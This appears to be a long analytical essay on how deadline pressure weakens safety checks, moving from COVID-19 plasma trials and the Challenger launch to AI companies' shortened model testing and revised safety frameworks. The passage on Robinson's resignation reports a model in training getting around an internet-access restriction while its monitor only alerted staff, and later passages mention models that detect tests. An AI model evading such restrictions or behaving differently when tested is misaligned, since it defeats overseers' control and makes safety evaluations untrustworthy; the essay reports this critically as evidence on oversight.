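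Researchers had no untreated patients for comparison, so they measured the antibodies in the plasma that 3,082 patients had received. Among patients not on ventilators, fewer had died after plasma rich in antibodies than after plasma with few. Doctors had not known the antibody levels when they gave the plasma, so they could not have saved the best units for the healthiest patients, which makes the evidence stronger. But the comparison doesn't show that either kind of plasma was better than none, because plasma with few antibodies might have done harm.

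The FDA authorized plasma for hospital patients on 23 August 2020. At the announcement, its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with COVID-19. He overstated the benefit by a factor of about seven. In the programme's data, about 14 percent of patients who received weak plasma died within a week, against about 9 percent of those who received strong plasma. This was a relative reduction of 35 percent, but it meant about five fewer deaths per hundred patients, and the comparison was with weak plasma rather than with no plasma. Hahn accepted the criticism and corrected himself the next day.

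One day before the announcement, Trump had accused the FDA of delaying treatments until after the November election. Given the timing, political pressure could plausibly have influenced the decision, but FDA scientists had also concluded that plasma met the low legal standard of "may be effective".

Evidence that convalescent plasma did not help hospital patients came in January 2021. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* compared 5,795 patients who were assigned plasma with 5,763 who were not. In both groups, 24 percent died within 28 days. Plasma also did not help people leave hospital sooner or keep them off ventilators. Low antibody levels in the plasma can't explain these results, because RECOVERY accepted only donations well above the FDA's threshold for "high".

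Researchers elsewhere acted quickly on the result. *A randomized placebo-controlled trial of convalescent plasma for adults hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that on 16 March 2021, six days after RECOVERY's full results appeared, the trial's monitoring board recommended ending enrolment.

### How wide access delays the answer

CIOMS had warned that easy access to an unproven treatment can leave trials short of patients. Someone who joins a randomised trial may have only an even chance of getting the treatment, and doctors who already believe in it have little reason to suggest the trial.

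The trial in the earlier example needs about 2,900 patients. If its hospitals admit 500 suitable patients a week and half of them join, recruitment takes 12 weeks. If easy access to the treatment cuts that share to one in ten, recruitment takes 58 weeks. In the extra 46 weeks, those hospitals would treat another 23,000 patients without knowing whether the treatment works.

When the RECOVERY researchers searched for other randomised trials of convalescent plasma in March 2021, they found ten good enough to pool. Together these had enrolled 1,495 patients, while the American access programme alone had treated more than 100,000. If one in ten of the programme's patients had entered a randomised comparison, that comparison would have been nearly as large as RECOVERY's.

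Another obstacle, besides free access, was that many American hospitals had no trial to offer. An outbreak can pass through a city before its hospitals are ready to start one. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official who later became its acting commissioner, described the situation as "starvation in the midst of plenty", according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force ‘Soul Searching’ Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. Trials competed for patients at the big medical centres while people elsewhere died without access to any trial.

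### The case for access

Woodcock's remark can also support the opposite policy. Withholding plasma from a patient in a small town with no trial nearby would have taught researchers nothing. Until June 2020 no treatment had been shown to reduce deaths from COVID-19, and plasma was a reasonable guess with a long history. It also turned out to be fairly safe. RECOVERY found no material harm in any group of patients. It would have been hard to defend refusing plasma to a dying patient for the sake of a trial they could not join.

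This argument justifies access for people who can't join a trial, a limit the hydroxychloroquine authorization formally included. The argument doesn't justify open access at a hospital that could run a trial, especially when the treatment is scarce. If there is only enough plasma for half the patients, a lottery is a fair way to choose who gets it, and it also creates a randomised trial.

Plasma did help some people, though mostly not the ones the access programme had treated. Patients in RECOVERY had been ill for a median of nine days when they joined, by which time many were making their own antibodies. A trial led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University gave plasma to outpatients within about nine days of their first symptoms. Of the 592 who received plasma rich in antibodies, 17 (2.9 percent) later needed hospital care, compared with 37 of the 589 (6.3 percent) who received ordinary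 plasma. Another American trial, in 511 people who had come to emergency departments, found no clear benefit.

In December 2021 the FDA limited the authorization for convalescent plasma to patients with weakened immune systems, who may not make enough antibodies. The reasoning is plausible, but there is less evidence about these patients than about other hospital patients. In the RECOVERY trial, plasma showed no benefit even among people who had no detectable antibodies when they joined, although most of them presumably had normal immune systems and would soon have made their own.

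The Johns Hopkins trial recruited from June 2020 to October 2021, so its results came after vaccines and purpose-made antibody drugs were available. People who believed in plasma in the spring of 2020 had the most to gain from testing it in patients early in their illness. The access programme could not have found the benefit of early treatment, because it treated people already in hospital.

### Too many small trials

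In a study published in early 2021, Woodcock and her FDA colleague Kevin Bugin reviewed the COVID-19 treatment trials under way around the world. Only 5 percent of trial arms, the groups of patients within a trial that each receive one treatment, were both randomised and large enough to give a usable answer, even by what Woodcock called "pretty generous criteria" (Outsourcing-Pharma, *FDA leader*, 2021). She said the rest produced "tantalizing information" that led doctors towards treatments that might be useless or harmful (Oakes, *Government and pharma search for post-pandemic silver linings*, 2021). She proposed to "randomize the first patient" in the next emergency.

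*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* gave a higher figure, judging 29.9 percent of early trials on the main American registry to be informative. It used different criteria and counted whole trials, including prevention trials, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Even by the higher figure, about seven in ten trials were unlikely to settle any question.

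Much of the waste came from duplication. By 8 June 2020, researchers had registered 562 randomised COVID-19 trials, and 132 of them tested hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*. Three days earlier, RECOVERY's investigators had announced that hydroxychloroquine did not work in hospital patients.

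Sacks and North (2021) calculated that many American randomised trials of COVID-19 treatments were too small to detect an important fall in deaths. If the patients who agreed to join trials of one class of treatment had all been in a single trial, it would have had a better than 98 percent chance of detecting the same fall.

In slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2021), Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, concluded that badly designed and undersized trials "can do more harm than good" in a pandemic. London and Kimmelman had warned of the same danger in 2020. But the counts come from a system that was fragmented before the virus arrived, so they don't show how much of the waste was due to the emergency and how much was normal.

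### The Surgisphere papers

Bad evidence also misled people who doubted hydroxychloroquine. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of more than 96,000 patients, reporting that the drug brought no benefit and was associated with a higher risk of death. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company that said it had collected them from hospitals around the world. The World Health Organization paused a major trial of the drug because of the paper and restarted it on 3 June, according to Research Professional News' *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues*.

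Critics questioned the data almost at once. CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* reported that more than 100 doctors and scientists had signed an open letter asking for an independent check. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) that they had commissioned an outside review of Surgisphere's data. The company would not hand over the full dataset, so the three withdrew the paper 13 days after it appeared.

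The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a second paper based on Surgisphere data, about heart drugs in 8,910 COVID-19 patients at 169 hospitals. Its authors said they had never had access to the raw data, according to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*.

The *Lancet* paper was roughly right that hydroxychloroquine didn't help hospital patients, but nobody could check its data, so it couldn't establish this. Its immediate effect was to interrupt one of the trials that could test whether the drug helped.

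### Whether fast review lowered quality

Studies that compare COVID-19 papers with others have consistently found the COVID-19 papers weaker. *Following the science?* examined papers in four leading journals and rated 33 percent of the COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, compared with 73 percent of the others.

Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, looked at a much wider range of journals. They matched 539 COVID-19 papers with papers of the same type that the same journals had published a year earlier, and scored both on standard checklists:

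| Type of study | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case series, which describe patients without a comparison group (score out of 5) | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies, which follow groups over time (out of 8) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies, which compare people with and without an illness (out of 8) | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Studies of diagnostic tests (share with low risk of bias) | 23% | 45% |

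Journals took a median of 13 days to accept a COVID-19 paper, compared with 110 days for the earlier papers. The evidence that fast review caused the low scores is mixed. Jung and colleagues found lower scores among the case series and cohort studies that were accepted fastest, but no link between speed and quality among case–control studies and studies of diagnostic tests. The case–control comparison covered only about 45 papers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

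Some of the gap has little to do with reviewers. Only 56 percent of the COVID-19 cohort studies had followed patients for long enough, compared with 93 percent of the earlier ones, but long follow-up was impossible in the first months of a new disease. Other faults were avoidable. In 1.5 percent of the COVID-19 papers and 11.5 percent of the earlier ones, excluding case series, researchers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed. Reviewers can reject a study that is too small, but they can't add patients to it, even with more time.

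Slower review might have stopped the French paper, whose faults were visible in the published text, but probably not the Surgisphere papers, because journal reviewers rarely see raw data.

The RECOVERY trial is the best evidence that speed and accuracy are compatible. Its investigators announced the hydroxychloroquine result on 5 June 2020, before any journal had reviewed it and with follow-up complete for only about four-fifths of the patients. The early death rates were 25.7 percent with the drug and 23.5 percent without it, and the FDA used these figures to revoke its authorization of the drug ten days after the announcement. The final rates were 27.0 and 25.0 percent, which led to the same conclusion.

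## Deadlines that shorten safety checks

The RECOVERY trial's investigators announced their hydroxychloroquine result once they had enough data to be confident in it. A company that commits to a launch date in advance sets a deadline for its safety work without knowing what that work will find. If the testers still have doubts on that date, someone has to decide whether those doubts justify delaying the launch.

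### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, asked NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers worried that cold could stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and make them slower to close a gap. Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight.

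NASA had already postponed the launch several times. Its managers asked Thiokol for more data to show that the cold was a more serious problem than the company had previously said. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer for what was meant to be five minutes and came back after about half an hour. They now called the evidence on temperature "inconclusive" and therefore recommended a launch, according to testimony by Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering had opposed launching but reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management, according to the Online Ethics Center. McDonald refused to sign the approval, so his boss signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

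When the data are inconclusive, a shuttle stays on the ground if a launch requires evidence of safety, but flies if a delay requires evidence of danger. Thiokol later said that its engineers "could not prove that it was unsafe to fly" below 53 degrees. They had little chance of proving it, because no shuttle had flown with colder seals and they had one evening. A deadline can reverse the burden of proof in this way even if nobody announces a change in the rules, because the scheduled event goes ahead by default when whoever has to supply the evidence runs out of time.

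The engineers did have better evidence than they used. Managers had compared the temperatures of the flights on which seals were damaged, which ranged from 53 to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage:

| Seal temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged seals |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Anyone with the flight records could have drawn up this table that evening. Haste may have contributed to the mistake of leaving out the uneventful flights, but people also make that kind of mistake when they have months to think.

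The Rogers Commission also found a failure of communication. The officials who made the final decision didn't know about the recent trouble with the seals, Thiokol's written advice or the engineers' continued opposition. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The reversed burden of proof explains why Thiokol dropped its objection, but it doesn't fully explain why NASA's senior officials never had to consider it.

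### How a broken rule becomes normal

Thiokol engineers testified that they had been discussing the problem with the seals for years, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters. After some flights they found that hot gas had eroded the rubber, which the design did not allow for. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers gradually took each return as evidence that some erosion was acceptable.

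The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and described a process she called "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept a broken safety rule as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. She concluded that NASA's managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because over years of earlier decisions they had come to see damaged seals as routine. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

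Their belief rested on weak evidence. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would have had a 38 percent chance of all succeeding. Most of those launches also took place in warmer weather, so they were an even poorer guide to the risk of launching on a freezing morning.

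Emergency framing and normalization of deviance can reinforce each other. At first, someone has to justify skipping a check by arguing that time is short, but if nothing bad happens, others may be able to skip it later without giving a reason.

### Applying the idea to AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failure and illustrate them with Challenger, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

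| Mechanism | Example from an earlier disaster | Evidence offered about AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Companies compete with each other, and the United States with China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles returned safely with damaged seals | Models pass benchmarks and cause no catastrophe after release |
| Structural secrecy, when warnings don't reach people who can act on them | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with small faults informally and didn't report them | Safety researchers resigned, complaining that products came first |
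| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing staff did much of the safety certification that the US regulator was supposed to oversee | Companies define, run and enforce their own safety tests |

The evidence in the last row is the strongest, because anyone can read the companies' frameworks and see who wrote them. But AI companies never had a strong outside regulator whose independence could erode. Normalization of deviance also requires a rule to deviate from, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that in a new industry with no mature standard, whatever companies do becomes the standard. The concept of normalization is easiest to apply where a company has dropped one of its own practices.

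Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well. That detail helps in studying how a disaster develops, but the researchers acknowledge that these cases can't show how often the same mechanisms lead to one. Measuring that would also require studying organisations that worked under the same pressure and had no accident. The researchers cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry examined, including rail and healthcare. If the mechanisms are that common, finding them at an AI company is little evidence of how close it is to a catastrophe.

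Barkett and colleagues also concede that "consistency is not proof". A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To tell which, they suggest checking whether changes to written policies tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' moves, but they leave that study to others.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and news reports, and concluded that competition had weakened their ethics reviewers. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has ethics reviewers but they have little influence on what it does. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had a record of ethical disputes, so the two were very likely to appear together in the study. Microsoft had little visible conflict, but Frimpong still took it as a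 sign that companies with mature oversight are at risk. A fairer test would include companies under heavy competition with no known disputes, and specify in advance what result would count against the theory. Frimpong also worked alone, without interviews or internal records, so the individual reports about each company are more informative than the overall pattern.

### Google and Bard

Google already had similar technology when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had been slow to offer it to the public. In January 2023 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* described growing pressure at Google and Meta to move faster, based on interviews with six current and former employees. It also cited a *New York Times* report that Google had issued a "code red" and proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing possible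 harms. Google replied that it continued to test its AI to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

Some of the caution may have protected only Google. Employees were frustrated that the company held back advanced systems for fear of bad publicity. A faster review that ignored publicity but still looked for harm would have been an improvement.

A Bloomberg investigation in April 2023, which Insurance Journal carried in full as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google scored each product on its readiness for release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her colleagues that a score of 80 or 85 percent might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Some areas, such as child safety, still required 100 percent.

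Employees then tested Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT. One wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. Another posted a message asking the company not to launch a product that was "worse than useless", and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. In March 2023 members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said she overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

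Gennai replied that the decision hadn't been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reports that an anonymous former employee later alleged she had edited the reviewers' responses. The allegation comes from a single source, and the edits it describes could have either added risks or softened the warning. Either way, Google launched Bard after some of its own reviewers had objected.

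Google called Bard an "experiment" to lower expectations. Employees told Bloomberg that its leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of a product with that label. In medicine, by contrast, calling something an experiment brings in an ethics board, a consent form and usually someone to monitor the results.

These deadlines came from competition. The employees described a race with OpenAI and Microsoft, and none mentioned believing that superhuman AI was near. Competition doesn't explain everything, though, because Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, well before ChatGPT appeared. Gebru said that people at Google who warned of harm had never had much power.

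Neither report shows that a shorter review missed a danger. Google's reviewers found serious faults but lacked the authority to stop the launch. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Bloomberg didn't identify anyone Bard had injured.

### OpenAI's tests get shorter

Similar complaints about OpenAI go back to 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* whose author had interviewed over 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, Sam Altman seemed to be trying to get around safety processes "for expediency" shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him as chief executive. The board had already learned that the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases, had been broken. The summary doesn't say which processes Altman seemed to be avoiding or whether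 any harm resulted.

The next complaint concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, *The Washington Post* cited people familiar with the work who said safety staff had felt pressed to finish their tests in about a week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The report didn't identify a danger that longer testing would have caught.

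Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned the same month and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). His complaint fits the account of the GPT-4o tests but doesn't confirm it, because he was writing about the company's priorities in general. Miles Brundage, who left that October, criticised competition between countries. He argued for cooperation with China on AI safety and warned that a "zero-sum mentality" made cutting corners more likely, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He didn't report that the US government had asked OpenAI to shorten a test.

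In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was now giving evaluators only days to test its most powerful models. Testers said they had been given six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. A current tester called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious. City AM attributed the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said that automated tools and tests of nearly finished models allowed it to keep safety a priority.

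The fall in testing time from six months to a few days exaggerates how much work OpenAI dropped. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and its testers had to invent many of their methods. By 2025 testers could reuse those methods, and some new models were only modest improvements on the last. The shorter schedule was still a concern because, as a person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times*, testers had discovered some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months. This is the closest these reports come to evidence that short tests miss dangers, but it is one person's recollection about an older model, and it doesn't show that OpenAI missed anything in 2025.

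### The "code red" over GPT-5.2

OpenAI had its own "code red" in December 2025, two weeks after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's best on several measures. Altman delayed other projects to put more people and computing power into improving ChatGPT. OpenAI had declared code reds before, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described them as a way to focus the company on one goal in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

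OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Some staff had reportedly asked for more time on the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the release was a rushed response to Google. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had been building the model for months and that selected customers had been trying it for several weeks.

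Her timeline is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't built the model in a panic, since customers apparently had it before Altman gave the order. It is much weaker evidence about the safety tests. The customers were companies such as Notion and Zoom, which wanted to know whether the model was useful and had no particular reason to check whether it would help with weapons or try to deceive its users. Simo also said that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols, but she didn't say how long the tests had taken.

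The request for more time is also ambiguous, because staff may want another month to make a model better at coding, to look for dangers, or both. The executives who denied the rush spoke on the record, but they had an obvious reason to deny it. Google's new model clearly increased the pressure on OpenAI, so competition is the likely source of any hurry. There is no evidence that a belief in short timelines set the date, or that the GPT-5.2 tests missed a danger.

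In July 2026 Chen acknowledged the faster pace at OpenAI, telling staff that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that demands on safety were increasing, according to a memo quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. He was announcing that safety and research would merge under a vice-president who reported to him. The company said this would give safety staff a "more direct role" in decisions about launches, The Next Web reported. The merger may do that, because people who join a project early can change more than those who see it at the end. But it also puts safety staff under an executive responsible for the research they have to check, and Barkett and colleagues recommend the opposite.

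### Robinson's resignation

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

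Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases a model, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He asked for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

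Iterative deployment makes sense when mistakes are small enough to correct. Millions of users will try things that no tester thought of, and a company that releases a series of small improvements can fix problems as it goes. Robinson thinks mistakes will soon be too large to correct. He quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, on the risk that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If that is right, Robinson concluded, companies have to get things nearly right the first time. He argued that the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon calls for more care, as Lifland and colleagues did the following month.

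He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and to a later failure that OpenAI had reported, in which a model in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives these details. Both failures happened inside OpenAI before the models were released. They are evidence of weak controls, but they don't show that a shortened pre-release test let a dangerous model reach the public.

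An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and the company had shelved a model that September. Many commenters on the forum Hacker News suggested that Robinson had discovered his moral objections after making his money, or that frightening stories about AI were good publicity for a company planning to sell shares. Employees with valuable shares may well find it easier to resign, but that doesn't affect whether the monitoring system failed. Robinson's broader judgement about the culture is harder to check. It is one informed person's view, and OpenAI disputes it.

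Robinson blamed overconfidence and a habit of constant launches more than any particular competitor. This is a fourth possible cause, alongside competition, belief in short timelines and government pressure. A company could keep launching constantly even if all its rivals slowed down.

### Whether automated tests do the same work faster

OpenAI's defence of its shorter tests in 2025 is partly right. Automation can give a more thorough test in less time when testers can describe a danger in advance and a program can recognise it. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 10,000 attempts at a certain kind of request. A team that makes 1,000 attempts by hand has about a 10 percent chance of seeing this happen, while a program that makes 50,000 attempts overnight has a more than 99 percent chance.

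Extra attempts don't help if the program never makes the right kind of request or fails to flag a dangerous answer. People find new kinds of danger by following up odd results, and that takes time. Some questions also need human subjects. For example, to find out whether a model helps beginners carry out a difficult laboratory procedure, researchers have to recruit beginners and wait while they try it. And if a model can detect a test, as Robinson and Häggström both fear, running the same questions faster won't help, although a longer test might not either.

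Testing a nearly finished model saves time too, but the company still has to repeat the important tests on the final version. If late changes give the model new tools or much more time to reason, the earlier results could be badly out of date.

A company could measure what faster testing misses. It could release a model on the usual schedule after automated tests, have a human team keep testing for three months, and count the serious problems that only the team found. It could also plant known faults in a copy of the model and see which method caught them. The first experiment wouldn't delay a launch, but it would expose users to whatever the automated tests had missed. A company should therefore try it first on models that are only slightly more capable than the last. None of the reports on OpenAI's shorter tests mentions such a comparison.

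Faster testing also doesn't help reviewers who lack the power to stop a launch. Google's team finished evaluating Bard before the launch and concluded that it wasn't ready, but Google released it anyway.

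## Rules rewritten under pressure

When Google launched Bard over its reviewers' objections, anyone who saw the review could tell that the company had overruled them. An organisation that changes the rule first leaves no such evidence, and can truthfully say that it is following its policy when it does what the old rule forbade.

Many rule changes are justified, because rules go out of date and some were mistakes from the start. But a change that corrects a rule can read the same as one that lets people evade it, and American psychologists argued for more than a decade over which kind their own profession had made.

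### An ethics code that gave way to orders

The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, adopted a new ethics code in August 2002. Under the 1992 code, psychologists whose ethical duties conflicted with the law had to make known their commitment to the code and try to resolve the conflict responsibly. Standard 1.02 of the new code let them follow "the law, regulations, or other governing legal authority" if that failed. The code's introduction qualified this by referring to basic principles of human rights, but the enforceable standard did not. Another clause let psychologists do research without informed consent where the law or federal or institutional regulations permitted it.

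The APA began revising the code in the 1990s, and the drafters of Standard 1.02 were thinking largely of court orders, such as a judge's demand for a patient's records. The APA adopted the code less than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and critics later suspected that it had written the standard for the war on terror. They were probably wrong about the intent, but the wording was broad enough to cover a military order too. Critics compared it to the defence of "following orders" that the judges at Nuremberg had rejected.

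By early 2005, newspapers had reported that psychologists were advising interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. The American Psychological Association set up a task force on ethics and national security, and six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. The task force met for one weekend in June and concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on national security interrogations. It forbade psychologists to take part in torture or other cruel treatment and told them to report it. But it did not list the forbidden techniques or bind psychologists to international human rights standards, at a time when Justice Department lawyers were interpreting American law to permit waterboarding.

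The APA's board used its emergency powers to adopt the task force's report within days. The association's council, the larger body that normally sets policy, was due to meet in August, so the emergency procedure saved a few weeks.

### The Hoffman report and the objections to it

In 2014 the APA hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former prosecutor, to investigate. His report, published in July 2015, concluded that APA officials, chiefly the ethics director Stephen Behnke, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the 2005 guidance loose enough that it restricted psychologists no more than the department's own rules did. He thought their main motive was to please the department, a large employer of psychologists. Hoffman found no evidence that the APA officials knew abuse was continuing, but he thought they had reason to suspect it and had avoided finding out.

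In 2017, two former APA officials, including Behnke, and three retired military psychologists sued Hoffman, his law firm and the APA for defamation. They argued that the Defense Department had already banned abusive interrogation by 2005, that Hoffman had ignored or played down those bans, and that he had mistaken ordinary consultation for a conspiracy. In their view, psychologists who advised interrogators were there to prevent abuse.

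These objections matter for judging the people involved, because asking military psychologists about military rules is not sinister in itself. But even if the department's rules were strict in 2005, the APA had matched its guidance to a standard it did not control. If the department had loosened its rules, the APA's guidance would have given psychologists little reason to refuse.

The APA reversed itself slowly. In a 2008 referendum, about 59 percent of voting members supported barring psychologists from sites that held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights group. In 2010 the council amended Standard 1.02 so that nobody could use it to justify violating human rights. It withdrew the task force's report in 2013, eight years after the board had taken days to adopt the guidance. In August 2015,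 a month after Hoffman's report, the council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

AI companies have tied some of their safety rules to what their competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safeguards for models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It also provides that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Four conditions apply:

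- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

A rumour about a rival is not enough for OpenAI to lower its safeguards, and the company can't lower them secretly without breaking its own policy. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the public acknowledgement is the only one outsiders could easily check.

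The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose one careless company creates a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and five others could each add one percentage point by dropping a safeguard. Each of the five can reasonably call its contribution small next to the existing 10 percent, but if they all drop a safeguard, the risk rises to about 15 percent.

The least careful company can also set the standard for everyone. If most companies' safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and one rival's rate 3, a company with this clause could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI wrote the condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and although it stops companies from undercutting one another, they could all still settle just above the least careful one.

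### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Under the policy, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

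Even this promise had an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic limited the exception in 2023 to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, sixteen months before version 3, Anthropic widened the exception to cover competition. Under version 2, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

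The policy changed in smaller ways too. Anthropic had promised to test its models at least every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. It reported the delay itself and lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible, since hurried testers find less, but the company could also have hired more testers and kept the interval.

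In May 2025 Anthropic put its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, into effect. That same month it narrowed the security part of ASL-3 so that it no longer required protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which theft by an insider would hardly affect. The argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before it had to meet the standard.

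### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections in its own plan. It moved stronger measures to the industry recommendations, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone. One of these measures is security good enough to stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model.

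Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. An appendix now requires it to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research, in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so.

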